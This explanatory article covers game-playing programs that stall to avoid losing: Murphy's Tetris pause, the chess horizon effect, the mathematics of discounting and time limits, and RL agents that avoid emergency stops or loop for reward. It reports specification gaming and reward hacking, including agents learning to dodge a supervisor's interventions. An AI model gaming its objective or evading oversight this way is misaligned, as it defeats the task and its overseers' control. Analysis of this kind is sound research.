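# Pausing and stalling by game-playing programs to avoid losing

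## Episodes, losses and what counts as stalling

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, described a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games by pressing buttons in a simulated copy of the 1980s console. In Tetris, the program stacked its pieces badly, paused just before the next piece would have ended the game, and never unpaused.

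Other programs have put off losing by not restarting play after a lost point, or by keeping a rally going indefinitely. These behaviors don't have the same cause. Distinguishing them requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

### The vocabulary of a game

In a simple example game, fruit falls from the top of the screen one piece at a time, and the player slides a basket left or right to catch it. Each catch earns 1 point. The first miss subtracts 5 points and ends the game. A pause button freezes the game for as long as the player likes.

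An episode is one run of this game, from the first fruit to the end. The program that plays is the agent, and the points are its reward, a number it receives at every step that may be positive, negative or zero. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced ALE, which became the standard software for learning agents to play Atari 2600 games. In ALE, the reward is typically the change in the game's score from one step to the next.

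A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In the fruit game, "move the basket under the lowest fruit" is a policy, and so is "press pause and do nothing more".

What a learning agent tries to make as large as possible is the return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards usually counted for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

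G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it comes after R₁. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent catches three pieces of fruit, one per step, then misses the fourth. Its return from the start is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − (0.729 × 5), or about −0.94. Without discounting it would be −2, so discounting softens the loss a little. At 0.99, a value that Pardo and colleagues used in many of their experiments, a reward still counts for about 37% as much if it comes a hundred steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a game could go on forever. If every episode has a fixed maximum length, the sum is finite anyway and γ can be 1.

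Episodes end in two ways, and the difference matters a lot for stalling. Termination is when the game's own rules end the episode, as with the missed fruit. Truncation is when something outside the game ends it while play could still go on, for example because the experimenter allows only a thousand steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library that standardises how learning programs connect to games and simulations, explains why a learner has to treat the two differently. Many algorithms estimate each situation's value, meaning the return to expect from there on. After termination that value is zero, because no further reward can come. After truncation the agent could have kept collecting rewards, so the algorithm should use its estimate of the return that would have followed.

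Their example is a car race. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent loses nothing if the car is about to crash just beyond the line. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent has a reason to drive a little slower and more safely, as though the race continued.

Atari experiments usually truncate episodes with a frame cap, a limit on the number of video frames in an episode. Bellemare and colleagues set theirs at 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, and their software offers such a limit because a few games might otherwise never end. If an agent delays a loss past the cap, the loss does not appear in its score.

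Whether an agent knows how much time is left can change which behaviour is best. Pardo and colleagues show this with a toy problem they call the Last Moment. The agent starts in a safe state where staying put earns nothing. Jumping earns 1 point but puts the agent in a trap with no exit, where it loses 1 point at every step from then on. The episode stops after a fixed number of steps. An agent that can see the remaining time learns to wait until the final step and then jump, so it gains the point and loses none in the trap. An agent without that information can't learn this, and its best option is never to jump.

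### Search, learning and selection

Murphy's Tetris player was a search program. Such a program has a simulator of the game and can save the state of play, try a sequence of button presses, see the result, and go back to try another. It then plays the opening presses that led to the best results by its own measure. ALE can save and restore a game in the same way, and Bellemare and colleagues used this to test search on Atari games.

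This kind of perfect foresight extends only a short way ahead. With 18 possible actions per frame and 60 frames per second, checking every sequence for one second ahead would take about 10⁷⁵ simulated steps. One of their search methods, which tried actions level by level up to a fixed budget, searched about a third of a second ahead. They report that in many games this was enough to collect immediate rewards and avoid death, but not much else.

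A search program can avoid losing without ever having lost a game. It pauses if pausing scores best among the futures it has just simulated, which can happen in the first game it plays.

A typical reinforcement learning agent has no simulator to consult. It plays many episodes, and after each step or episode it adjusts its policy or its value estimates in the light of the rewards that came. The learning agents that Bellemare and colleagues tested played 5,000 training episodes of a game, followed by 500 more in which learning was off and the researchers only recorded the score. For such an agent to learn to pause before a loss, it has to have pressed the pause button at the right sort of moment during training. It also needs to have met the loss often enough to register what it costs, and to have credited the difference to the button. None of that is guaranteed. (The line between the two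 approaches isn't sharp, since some systems learn a model of the game and then search in it.)

Evolutionary methods keep a population of policies, let each one play, and carry the highest scorers into the next generation along with random variations of them. Individual policies do not learn while they play. Selection depends only on the overall result, not on which action in which situation earned the points. A delaying trick that arises by chance mutation will spread if the policies that use it finish with higher totals.

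These differences affect how much we can infer from one case about another. Across the same 55 Atari games, the two search methods of Bellemare and colleagues together beat both the learning agents and some very simple fixed policies in 49. The learning agents date from 2012 and later ones are far stronger, so that gap is out of date. Still, a learning agent may rarely or never reach a behaviour that search finds easily, so a pause found by search is weak evidence of what a learning agent would do.

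### When a delay is stalling

Stalling is behaviour that postpones a loss without improving the chance of winning. It has something to offer only under three conditions:

1. losing costs the agent something;
2. some behaviour open to the agent postpones the loss;
3. time itself costs the agent little or nothing.

Losing can reduce an agent's total score even without a penalty. In a game that only adds points, losing ends the episode, so the agent misses any points it would have gone on to earn. If it would have earned no more points and the game doesn't penalize losing, the agent has no reason to put off the loss.

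Whether a program can postpone a loss depends partly on its controls. The Nintendo controller has a Start button, which pauses many games. The Atari joystick has 18 actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the button pressed), and none is a dedicated pause. An agent limited to those actions can stall only by how it plays, if the game allows it.

Waiting works against an agent when the reward includes a small penalty per step or when the game has its own clock. Murphy notes that in Super Mario Bros., Mario can stay out of danger for quite a while by standing at the start of the level, but only until the timer runs out. Some simulated-robot tasks instead give the agent a bonus for every step on which it hasn't fallen over. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent trained without discounting and without seeing the clock learned to actively stay in place, collecting at least that bonus.

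In Asteroids, the player steers a ship among drifting rocks and shoots them for points. A skilled player can survive for a very long time, and all three conditions may well hold: dying hurts the player's result, dodging postpones death, and taking longer carries no penalty. But a player who keeps shooting and scoring isn't stalling. Asteroids has no final victory, so "winning" in the definition has to mean getting ahead by the game's own measure, the score. A player who only dodged and never fired would be stalling. To tell whether a long episode involved stalling, one therefore has to check what the agent did with the time.

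Pausing the game is the clearest example of stalling. In the fruit game, an agent that has caught three pieces and is about to miss the fourth can pause and keep a return of 2.71, whereas playing on would reduce it to −0.94. Pausing doesn't improve its chances of catching the fruit. The Tetris pause works the same way.

Not every pause counts as stalling. Murphy's program also played Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, and on its last life it would pause when things looked bad. Once, it stayed paused for about a thousand frames while it tried randomly generated continuations until one looked good. It then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. Unlike the Tetris pause, this one gave the program time to search and let it resume play in a better position, much as a long think helps a chess player, so it falls outside the definition.

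Scoring loops, in which a program repeats actions that earn small rewards and never advance the game, are not stalling, though they can look like it because they also go on indefinitely. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat in a racing game circles a lagoon hitting the same three targets and never finishes the course. No defeat is imminent, and the agent would have the same reason to circle if losing carried no penalty. The loop is a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Stalling is often specification gaming too, but its purpose is to avoid losing points rather than to gain them.

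An agent that sits idle because it never learned which button starts play looks the same on screen as one that idles to avoid losing. It technically meets all three conditions: it would be worse off if it lost, idling postpones the loss, and idling carries no penalty. It still shouldn't count as stalling, because an agent that has hardly ever started a game has hardly ever lost one, and nothing in its training could have taught it that idling beats losing. The definition should therefore require that the behaviour occurs because it postpones a loss. The 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced a much-used collection of such cases, makes a similar distinction when it reserves the term "specification gaming" for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor.

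An agent that stalls to avoid losing and one that never found the start button both score zero, so scores alone can't distinguish them. In principle, an experimenter can do so by removing the penalty for losing and retraining the agent. An agent that was stalling to avoid the penalty should then stop, while one that never found the start button should behave as before. The experimenter can also start the game for the agent and see whether it can play.

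An agent won't necessarily delay even when all three conditions hold and delaying yields the higher return. The Tetris program could try the pause in its simulator at the moment it was needed. A learning agent has to come across the delay during training, find that it raises its return, and keep using it while the rest of its play changes. The question for the following cases is how reliably agents learn to delay when the rules of the game allow it.

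## How the Tetris program chose its moves and why it paused

Murphy's system consists of two programs, learnfun and playfun. In the abstract of a 2013 talk, Murphy explained that one deduces what "winning" is from watching a human play, and the other searches for the button presses that "win" the most. Neither program contains the rules of Tetris or any other game, and neither uses the picture or the sound. They use only the console's working memory, which consists of 2,048 bytes, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The score, the level and the character's position are stored in that memory, but nothing identifies which bytes hold them.

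### How learnfun defined progress

learnfun starts from a recording of a person playing briefly. For Super Mario Bros. this was about 4,000 frames, or a little over a minute. It looks for numbers in memory that went up during the recording, since Murphy assumed that winning always involves some number getting bigger.

A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., level 1-4 is followed by level 2-1, so the second number falls even though the player has advanced. learnfun therefore uses lexicographic orderings, which compare lists by their first number and use later numbers only to break ties, so (2, 1) is higher than (1, 4).

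Learnfun builds an ordering by starting with an empty list and adding bytes one at a time, choosing at random among those that qualify. A byte qualifies if its value never decreases from one frame to the next while the bytes already in the list stay the same, and if it increases at least once. When no more bytes qualify, the list is complete and serves as one objective.

Any one objective might be useless, for example if it tracks a byte that only rose once. So learnfun generates 50 from the whole recording and many more from parts of it, and then gives each a weight. It sorts all the values that the objective took during the recording, removes duplicates, and works out how far up this sorted list the game was at any moment, as a fraction V between 0 and 1. The weight is

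w = V(last frame) − V(first frame)

with negative results set to zero. An objective that climbs from the bottom of its range to the top gets a weight close to 1. One that ends where it began gets 0.

This formula favours frame counters, which games often keep in memory and which go up as time passes whatever the player does. A counter that rises through the whole recording scores about as high as any objective can, although it doesn't measure how well anyone is playing. Murphy plotted the objectives that learnfun found for Tetris, and some of them appear to be frame counters, rising smoothly from beginning to end.

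learnfun also cuts the recorded button presses into chunks of 10 frames, called motifs, and weights each by how often it occurs. The controller has eight buttons and therefore 256 possible combinations per frame, most of them useless. Murphy's first attempt tried all 256 at every frame and picked the best, and at most it made Mario twitch on the spot. Motifs restrict the search to things a person actually pressed.

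### How playfun chose ten frames at a time

playfun plays on the simulated console, called an emulator, and maintains 40 "futures", which are planned sequences of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames (from just under a second to about 13 seconds). It makes them by stringing motifs together. A round of the search then goes roughly as follows:

1. playfun takes the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate for what to press next. If some are identical, it fills the gaps with random motifs.
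2. It plays each candidate from the current position, then tries all 40 futures from where that candidate leads.
3. It compares the memory at the end of each trial with the memory at the start and scores the change using the weighted objectives.
4. It commits to the candidate with the highest total, counting only the futures in which the objectives went up.
5. It drops the five futures that did worst overall, replaces seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and extends any that have become too short.

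The program ran about 1,600 trials for every sixth of a second of play. On a high-end desktop computer, it took about an hour to produce 1,000 frames of output.

Counting only the good futures makes some sense because playfun controls the buttons. It needs only one good continuation and can avoid the bad ones. An earlier version judged each position partly by the worst of several random futures, and Mario then hesitated in front of medium-sized pits.

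Nothing in this procedure represents losing. The recording didn't need to contain a loss, and no objective is labelled "stay alive". The program treats a loss as bad only if it makes numbers in memory fall, which can take a while. When Mario dies, memory hardly changes until the game sends him back to a checkpoint. Murphy notes that playfun therefore can't avoid death properly unless its longest futures last longer than the gap between death and restart.

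### Why the pause scored best in Tetris

Playfun began the Tetris run by switching between the menu and the title screen for several seconds. Once the game started, it placed the pieces worse than randomly, in Murphy's judgement. He suggests this is because each placed piece earns a few points, so placing pieces quickly would have looked like progress. Playfun cleared no lines. As the screen filled up, it briefly played something like real Tetris, then paused for good when one more piece would have ended the game.

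The program could pause only because Start was among its motifs. The person recording Tetris has to press Start to get through several menu screens. Murphy makes the same point about Bubble Bobble, where it takes two presses to enter the game and the second ended up in the motifs. learnfun ignores everything before the player's first input, so a game with fewer menus that needs only one press may have left playfun with no way to pause. Some of the altered futures swap Start with Select, so a recorded Select press could also have supplied a Start press.

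The loss also had to show up in the trials. Murphy thinks the late improvement in play probably happened because some futures had begun to reach game over. Until then, playfun could not measure any harm from piling up pieces.

It is less certain why a paused game would then beat the alternatives. Murphy gives no exact formula for scoring the futures, but for a related part of the program he adds the weights of the objectives that rose and subtracts the weights of those that fell. Suppose playfun scored futures the same way and had only three objectives, with these invented weights: 1 for a clock, 0.9 for the score and 0.7 for a count of pieces. A future that safely places another piece raises all three and gets 2.6. A future that reaches game over and resets the score and the count gets 1 − 0.9 − 0.7, or −0.6, which playfun ignores when it rates a candidate. A paused future leaves the score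 and the count unchanged while the clock keeps rising, so it gets 1.

With numbers like these, playfun would not pause while it can still place pieces safely, because playing on scores 2.6 and pausing scores 1. When every way of playing on leads to game over within the trial, pausing scores higher. That would fit the timing of the Tetris pause quite well. Without the clock, a paused future would score 0, the same as a candidate whose futures all end in game over, and the two would tie.

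There is decent evidence that clocks affected playfun elsewhere. In discussing Bubble Bobble, Murphy says that paused states probably look like modest progress, since memory locations such as the music cursor (the game's place in its soundtrack) keep advancing. During development, he sometimes found that the motif "press no buttons" had gained so much weight that all 40 futures consisted of waiting, which he attributes to frame counters and the music cursor. In response, he capped each motif's weight and kept some futures fully random.

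For Tetris, though, this part of the explanation is an inference. Murphy identifies probable frame counters among the objectives, but he doesn't say whether they kept running while the game was paused or whether they led the program to pause. He also doesn't report a run without the counters, which would be the obvious test.

playfun made a new choice every 10 frames, six times per second of game time, and could press Start each time. The game therefore stayed paused only as long as playfun kept choosing candidates that left it paused.

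### The same program in Bubble Bobble and Super Mario Bros.

The long pause in Bubble Bobble came from the same procedure, and it could end well because playfun's futures were replaced while it paused. Every round removes the first 10 frames from all 40 futures, whether or not playfun used them, so none of the original futures remain after 800 frames. The thousand-frame pause took roughly 100 rounds, long enough to replace them all before playfun found a good continuation. Murphy describes this as burning through the futures. He considers letting playfun skip a turn so that it could get new futures without pressing Start.

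In Tetris, the same turnover of plans did not help. The stack had reached the top of the screen and the next piece was about to end the game, so any new plan would have led to the same loss as soon as it unpaused. playfun paused in the same way whether or not the game still had a way out, but the pause was useful thinking time only if there was one, and otherwise a permanent stall.

playfun was also inconsistent about avoiding death within a single game. Early in Bubble Bobble, it wasted lives. Murphy notes that this is common in games where the character reappears quickly, because the program then treats death as a fast way of moving to the starting corner. The *Specification Gaming Examples* list, a spreadsheet of submitted cases, lists this separately as "Dying to Teleport". playfun began pausing only on its last life. It eventually reached level 5, one level further than the recording,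 and Murphy stopped it there, partly because it was pausing so much.

Super Mario Bros. shows more clearly how little the program protected its character. After finishing World 1-2 cleanly, playfun made Mario jump straight into the first pit of World 1-3, a trivial one. Murphy believes this was the best future available. Dying there only sent Mario back one screen, the number of lives wasn't in the objectives, and the other futures were probably struggling to make progress. The jump makes sense if playfun's choices depended only on which numbers fell and by how much, but it would be strange if playfun generally avoided losing.

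Playfun didn't pause Pac-Man either. On the first level, it ended up too far from the last 13 dots for any of its futures to reach them, and it ran into the ghosts. Murphy doesn't say whether Start was among the motifs for that game, so playfun may have had no way to pause.

This evidence comes from very few runs. Murphy tuned the settings on Super Mario Bros., then ran the program on six other games and reported what happened the first time. He gives no figures for repeated runs of Tetris. Because both the objectives and the futures involve random choices, a second run might have paused earlier or lost. The case shows that this kind of search can end in a permanent pause, but not how often that happens.

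### What retellings get wrong

The *Specification Gaming Examples* list says in one line that the Tetris program paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post, repeated almost the same words as an example of agents taking an easy path to their goals. This description is accurate as long as "to avoid losing" means "because the alternatives made numbers in memory fall". But the list has no column for the type of program, and its entries mix search, evolution and reinforcement learning. A reader could easily mistake the Tetris player for a learning agent like the boat that circled the lagoon.

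Press coverage made this assumption easier to make. Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* described the work as a sign that AI can learn to play games. (It also noted that Murphy presented his paper at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April and known for spoof research, and that he insists the work is real.) Kotaku Australia later wrote that Murphy used high scores to try to teach AI programs to play, and that the program tried to get as high a score as possible.

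The system learned in two ways. learnfun derived motifs and objectives from the recording, and those objectives were not limited to a high score. playfun adjusted the weights of its motifs as it played, raising those that seemed to bring progress. Murphy describes his results as coming from the first run on each game, so the program did not learn to pause by training over repeated losses. The only losses before the pause were simulated ones within that same game, and they affected only which futures playfun kept.

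The pause is also hard to explain if the program was maximizing only its score. A paused game earns no points, and the losing piece doesn't subtract any, so pausing would have gained the program nothing. Pausing helps only if some objectives fall at game over or keep rising while the game is frozen, and playfun's objectives very likely included both kinds.

Cracked's *Tetris* was more accurate. It correctly explained that the program wasn't designed for Tetris and worked by raising variables that represent progress in the game. But it also said that the AI "concluded" that its best move was to pause and give up. Murphy's own joke about the result, "the only winning move is not to play", invites this reading. The program compared about 40 short sequences of button presses every sixth of a second, without judging the game as a whole, and the sequences that left the game paused kept scoring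 highest.

### The horizon effect in chess programs

Programs that look a limited distance ahead had been delaying losses for decades before the Tetris program. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the problem the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Chess programs can't search to the end of the game, so they stop at some depth and estimate who is ahead. Berliner traced the effect to an interaction between the rule that stops the search and the function that makes the estimate. Anything the estimate can't detect where the search stops has no influence on the program's choice of move.

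Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) works through an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop on a4 (ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* gives the position in modern notation). The program, playing White, searches three ply, meaning three moves counting both sides, and then checks for pending captures. If the bishop retreats immediately, Black advances a pawn and shuts it in, and the program detects that it will lose the bishop. But the program finds that it can first push a pawn to attack Black's knight. Black's best reply is to take that pawn, and then the bishop retreats. The search stops there, at three ply. Black has no immediate capture that wins the bishop, so the program counts it as saved.

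It isn't saved, of course. Black can still advance the pawn and trap it, and White is now a pawn down as well. On its next turn the program finds the threat again and looks for another way to postpone it, perhaps by giving up a rook for Black's bishop. Berliner had seen programs carry on like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. He called this the negative horizon effect. (In the positive version, a program grabs an advantage too early because it can't detect that the advantage would be bigger later.)

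Greenblatt's 1967 chess program had a partial fix. When a new line of play looked best, the program searched it two ply further to check that the improvement lasted. In Berliner's example this would expose the threat to the bishop, but it only works for threats that take one move to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon back isn't an adequate cure. His own approach applied the same rules in the main search and in the check at the end of it, so that a threat couldn't drop out of the analysis between the two. Tony Marsland still called the problem an unresolved defect in a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki.

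Like playfun when it paused Tetris, the chess program searches a limited distance ahead, finds a loss there, and picks a move that removes the loss from the part of the future it examines. A moment later it faces the same choice and makes another delaying move. But the chess program is making a mistake about the game. The bishop will fall anyway, the delaying moves lose pawns and pieces, and a deep enough search would reveal this. playfun was right about what would happen if it stayed paused. However far ahead it looked, the score would be intact and no piece would be falling, so deeper search wouldn't have given it a reason to unpause.

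The horizon effect better explains how playfun got into trouble than why it paused. Its longest futures covered about 13 seconds, and for most of the game its terrible stacking took longer than that to have consequences. Longer futures might have led it to stack more sensibly from the start. Once the stack had reached the top, the problem became its objectives, which rated a frozen game above a finished one.

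## When delaying a loss raises the return and when ending early does

Unlike playfun, a reinforcement learning agent is trained to increase its return. Delaying a loss can raise the return even when the delay changes nothing else about the game.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose an agent is going to lose whatever it does, and losing carries a penalty of L points. If it loses now, its return from this point is −L. It could also stall for T steps, with a penalty of c points per step, and then lose.

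The first step of stalling costs c, the second γc, the third γ²c, and so on. Over T steps these add up to c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). The loss comes T steps later, so it counts for only γ^T × L. The value of stalling is therefore

V = −c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) − γ^T L

Stalling is better than losing now if V is greater than −L, which rearranges to

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) < (1 − γ^T)L

As long as γ is below 1, the factor (1 − γ^T) is positive and cancels, leaving

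c < (1 − γ)L

Whether stalling is worthwhile does not depend on how long the delay lasts. Putting the loss off by one step reduces it by (1 − γ)L but adds a penalty of c, and the same comparison applies at the next step, so if stalling for one step is worthwhile, stalling for a thousand is too.

With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.01 points per step:

| Cost per step | Lose now | Stall 50 steps, then lose | Stall 500 steps, then lose |
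|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.61 | −0.007 |
| 0.005 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.02 | −1 | −1.39 | −1.99 |

Delaying the loss by 500 steps without penalty shrinks it to about 0.007. Atari agents commonly choose an action once every four frames, or 15 times a second, so 500 steps take about half a minute.

The same inequality covers games that reward the agent for each step it survives. There c is negative, so delaying a loss always raises the return. The inequality also covers wins, if we treat a win worth W as a loss of −W. The agent then gains by delaying its win whenever the bonus per step is above (1 − γ)W. With γ = 0.99 and a win worth 1 point, a bonus of 0.02 per step is enough. If the ending carries no penalty (L = 0) but every step does, the agent gets the highest return by ending the episode at once.

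### Without discounting

When γ = 1, the penalties for waiting add up to cT and the loss keeps its full size however late it comes, so the return from stalling is −cT − L. Any finite delay leaves the return unchanged if c = 0 and lowers it if c > 0.

Stalling then raises the return only if the loss never arrives within the episode. A stall that lasts forever with no per-step penalty returns 0 instead of −L. A frame cap can also prevent the loss by ending the episode first. If each step carries a penalty of c and N steps remain before the cap, stalling until the cap gives a total penalty of cN, so it beats losing when c is below L/N. At four frames per step, a cap of 18,000 frames allows 4,500 steps. With L = 1, an agent at the start of the episode should stall only if the penalty per step is below about 0.0002 points. With 45 steps left, the threshold rises to about 0.022.

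The cap helps a discounted agent too, because the loss disappears instead of shrinking. The threshold becomes (1 − γ)L/(1 − γ^N). With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and N = 100 steps left, it is about 0.016 rather than 0.01.

### Stalling forever or playing on

In most games the loss isn't certain. Suppose that by playing on, the agent wins W points with probability p and otherwise loses L. Playing on is worth pW − (1 − p)L on average, while a free and endless stall is worth 0. Stalling is better when

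p < L/(W + L)

If a win and a loss count equally, the agent should stall whenever it's more likely to lose than to win. In the fruit game, a catch earns 1 point and a miss loses 5, so the agent should stall when its chance of a catch is below 5/6. An agent that catches four pieces out of five would therefore get a higher return by pausing. Discounting doesn't change these thresholds, because it shrinks gains and losses by the same factor, but a penalty for waiting lowers them. If γ = 0.99, a win earns 1 point, a loss subtracts 1 and each step of waiting subtracts 0.005, an endless stall returns −0.5. That is better than an immediate win-or-lose attempt only when the chance of winning is below 0.25.

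The p in this formula is the agent's chance of winning as it plays now. An agent that still loses nearly every point gets a higher return from stalling, even if it would win most points with more training.

If winning earns nothing (W = 0), the threshold is 1, and no way of playing earns a higher return than stalling forever. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a similar reward outside games. Its policy decides at each step whether to call a simulator and loses 1 point for each call. The policy could get the best possible return, 0, by never calling the simulator and never finishing the task, so the reward also includes a penalty for unfinished episodes.

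Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, observed this behaviour in Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a spacecraft on a pad. A supervisor triggers an emergency stop if the craft descends too fast near the ground. An existing method, RLIF, gives the agent −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, so a perfect landing earns no more than staying in the air. Agents trained this way learned to avoid the ground altogether. In tests that varied how quickly the supervisor reacted, they still landed successfully 62% of the time with immediate stops, but only 1–2% of the time with the longest delays. Agents trained with a method that also kept them close to an earlier, partly competent policy landed about 99% of the time at every delay.

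The same break-even formula applies when stopping is the risky choice. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model generates an image and repairs it in rounds until it declares the image done. Under one reward, the model lost 0.5 points for declaring a wrong image done and got no bonus for declaring a correct one done, so the break-even confidence for stopping was 1. A second reward added a bonus for correct declarations and a penalty for editing a correct image, which lowered the break-even confidence to 0.5. This is like raising W from zero to L in the formula.

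With the second reward, the model gave up too early. It declared 112 wrong images done, out of 116 final failures, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 79. The comparison used the same starting model and prompts but only a single random seed, so the three-point drop may be partly noise. (Continuing isn't stalling in this task, because another round can actually fix the image.)

### How time limits change what an agent learns

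The formulas give the return of each choice, but what an agent learns also depends on how its algorithm handles the end of an episode.

Many algorithms learn values by making small corrections. When an action earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old situation towards the target r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is its current estimate for the new one. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. At a termination, the target is just r.

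Algorithms differ in how they handle a time limit. Some treat it as a termination, which Pardo and colleagues call a common mistake when the real task has no limit. The target is then the reward r alone, so the agent learns nothing about what would have happened afterwards, including a loss. Other algorithms bootstrap, adding the discounted value estimate of the next state, γv(s′), to the target so that it includes the loss still to come.

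The effect of this on stalling depends on whether the stall can last. Suppose an agent is dodging an opponent but must eventually fail. If the cap counts as a termination, the agent escapes the loss by dodging until the cap. If the agent's update bootstraps at the cap instead, v(s′) includes the coming loss, so the agent gets only the ordinary benefit of delay.

A permanent pause is different. Every paused step earns 0 and leads back to the same paused state, so its value has to satisfy v = γv. For any γ below 1, the only solution is v = 0. So bootstrapping at the cap removes the gain from running out the clock, but a game that allows an endless pause still offers the agent a return of 0 for pausing. (With γ = 1, any number solves the equation, and the reward alone no longer determines the estimate.)

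If an agent can't see the clock and stays in the same place for a whole episode of N steps, the time limit is, to the agent, a 1/N chance per step that the episode ends there. If the algorithm treats that as a termination, this has the same effect as extra discounting, with γ replaced by γ(1 − 1/N). An agent with γ = 1 and 1,000-step episodes would learn as if γ were 0.999. The stalling threshold is then 0.001 × L, which is the L/N from above.

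Pardo and colleagues tested the different treatments on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move cost 1 point, staying put was free, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The same learning algorithm produced three different policies:

- An agent that could see the remaining time went to the closest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed put.
- An agent that couldn't see the time, and for which time-outs counted as terminations, always headed for the closest goal, even with too few steps left to reach it.
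- An agent that bootstrapped at time-outs always headed for the 50-point goal.

Staying put is correct only if the game really lasts three steps. The example shows that a time limit can make doing nothing the best choice, although the agent isn't stalling, because it has no loss to postpone.

A time limit can also lead an agent to take more risks near the end of an episode. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns points for moving forward without falling. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the agent could tell how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, since the episode would be over before it fell. With bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

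Handling the two kinds of ending separately is now routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice for off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026) describes software that speeds up such calculations and makes the same distinction.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs episodes past their nominal limit until the ignored rewards hardly matter. If no reward is larger than r_max, the discounted rewards still ignored after k extra steps add up to at most r_max × γ^k/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 point, bringing this below 0.01 takes 917 extra steps. That may require a lot of computation, and it wouldn't help against a stall that outlasts the extra steps.

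Mishandled time-outs can make delay look better than it is, but they can also produce estimates that are too low. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) discusses robot tasks in which researchers count a timed-out attempt as a failure, even though the robot might have succeeded with more time. Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on what would have happened after the cut-off.

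In 2026, Pronovost and colleagues found that the label on an ending can be enough to change an agent's behaviour. They fine-tuned a Lunar Lander policy with no penalty for emergency stops, so its behaviour should not have changed. But when they marked each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops, and its landing success collapsed. Their explanation is that a terminated episode earns no further reward, and that this outweighed everything else. They therefore mark stops as truncations, so that the target includes the value of continuing. They used a modern algorithm, so the problem is not limited to older methods.

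*ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive, describes the same effect for collisions. If a collision ends the episode, the agent learns only the return up to its first collision. Ending early therefore raises the return if the rewards it cuts off are negative and lowers it if they are positive.

### Positive and negative rewards

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the action with the highest value. The paper defines death as receiving no further observations, which for such an agent is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are zero or positive, and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an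 action whenever it can.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can reverse what the agent does. In a task that never ends, a constant shift adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policy is best. When episodes can end, adding k points per step adds k(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode of T steps, which favours long episodes if k is positive and short ones if it is negative. The theorems describe only the best possible behaviour, which no real program can compute in general, so they don't show whether learning agents behave the same way.

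*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies this in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations rather than a score. In GAIL, a popular method, a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is commonly either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. With either formula, the agent gets 0 once the episode has ended.

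They give a small example of how the positive version goes wrong. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second path goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. The classifier gives nothing for the step back, since the expert never took it, but it rewards the step from 1 to 2 both times. With γ = 0.99, the direct path has the higher return only if the reward for that step is below about 2% of the reward for the final step. In their example the two rewards are 0.3 and 0.477, so it is 63%. The direct path earns about 0.77 and the path with the detour about 1.06. (In actual training the classifier keeps changing, so this shows a pull towards loops rather than proving that the agent will loop forever.)

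In one experiment on Hopper, the classifier's output was fixed at 0.5, so the agent got the same positive reward at every step. It had no demonstrations to learn from but still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score. Hopper gives 1 point per step for staying upright and a standard episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent could score about that much just by not falling over. A constant positive reward was evidently enough to teach the agent to keep the episode going.

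They then tried tasks that reward speed, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. When the algorithm also learned a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at 0, the agent quickly learned the tasks. This fits the theory well, although the paper reports only that the agent failed, not how long the arm spent looping or hovering.

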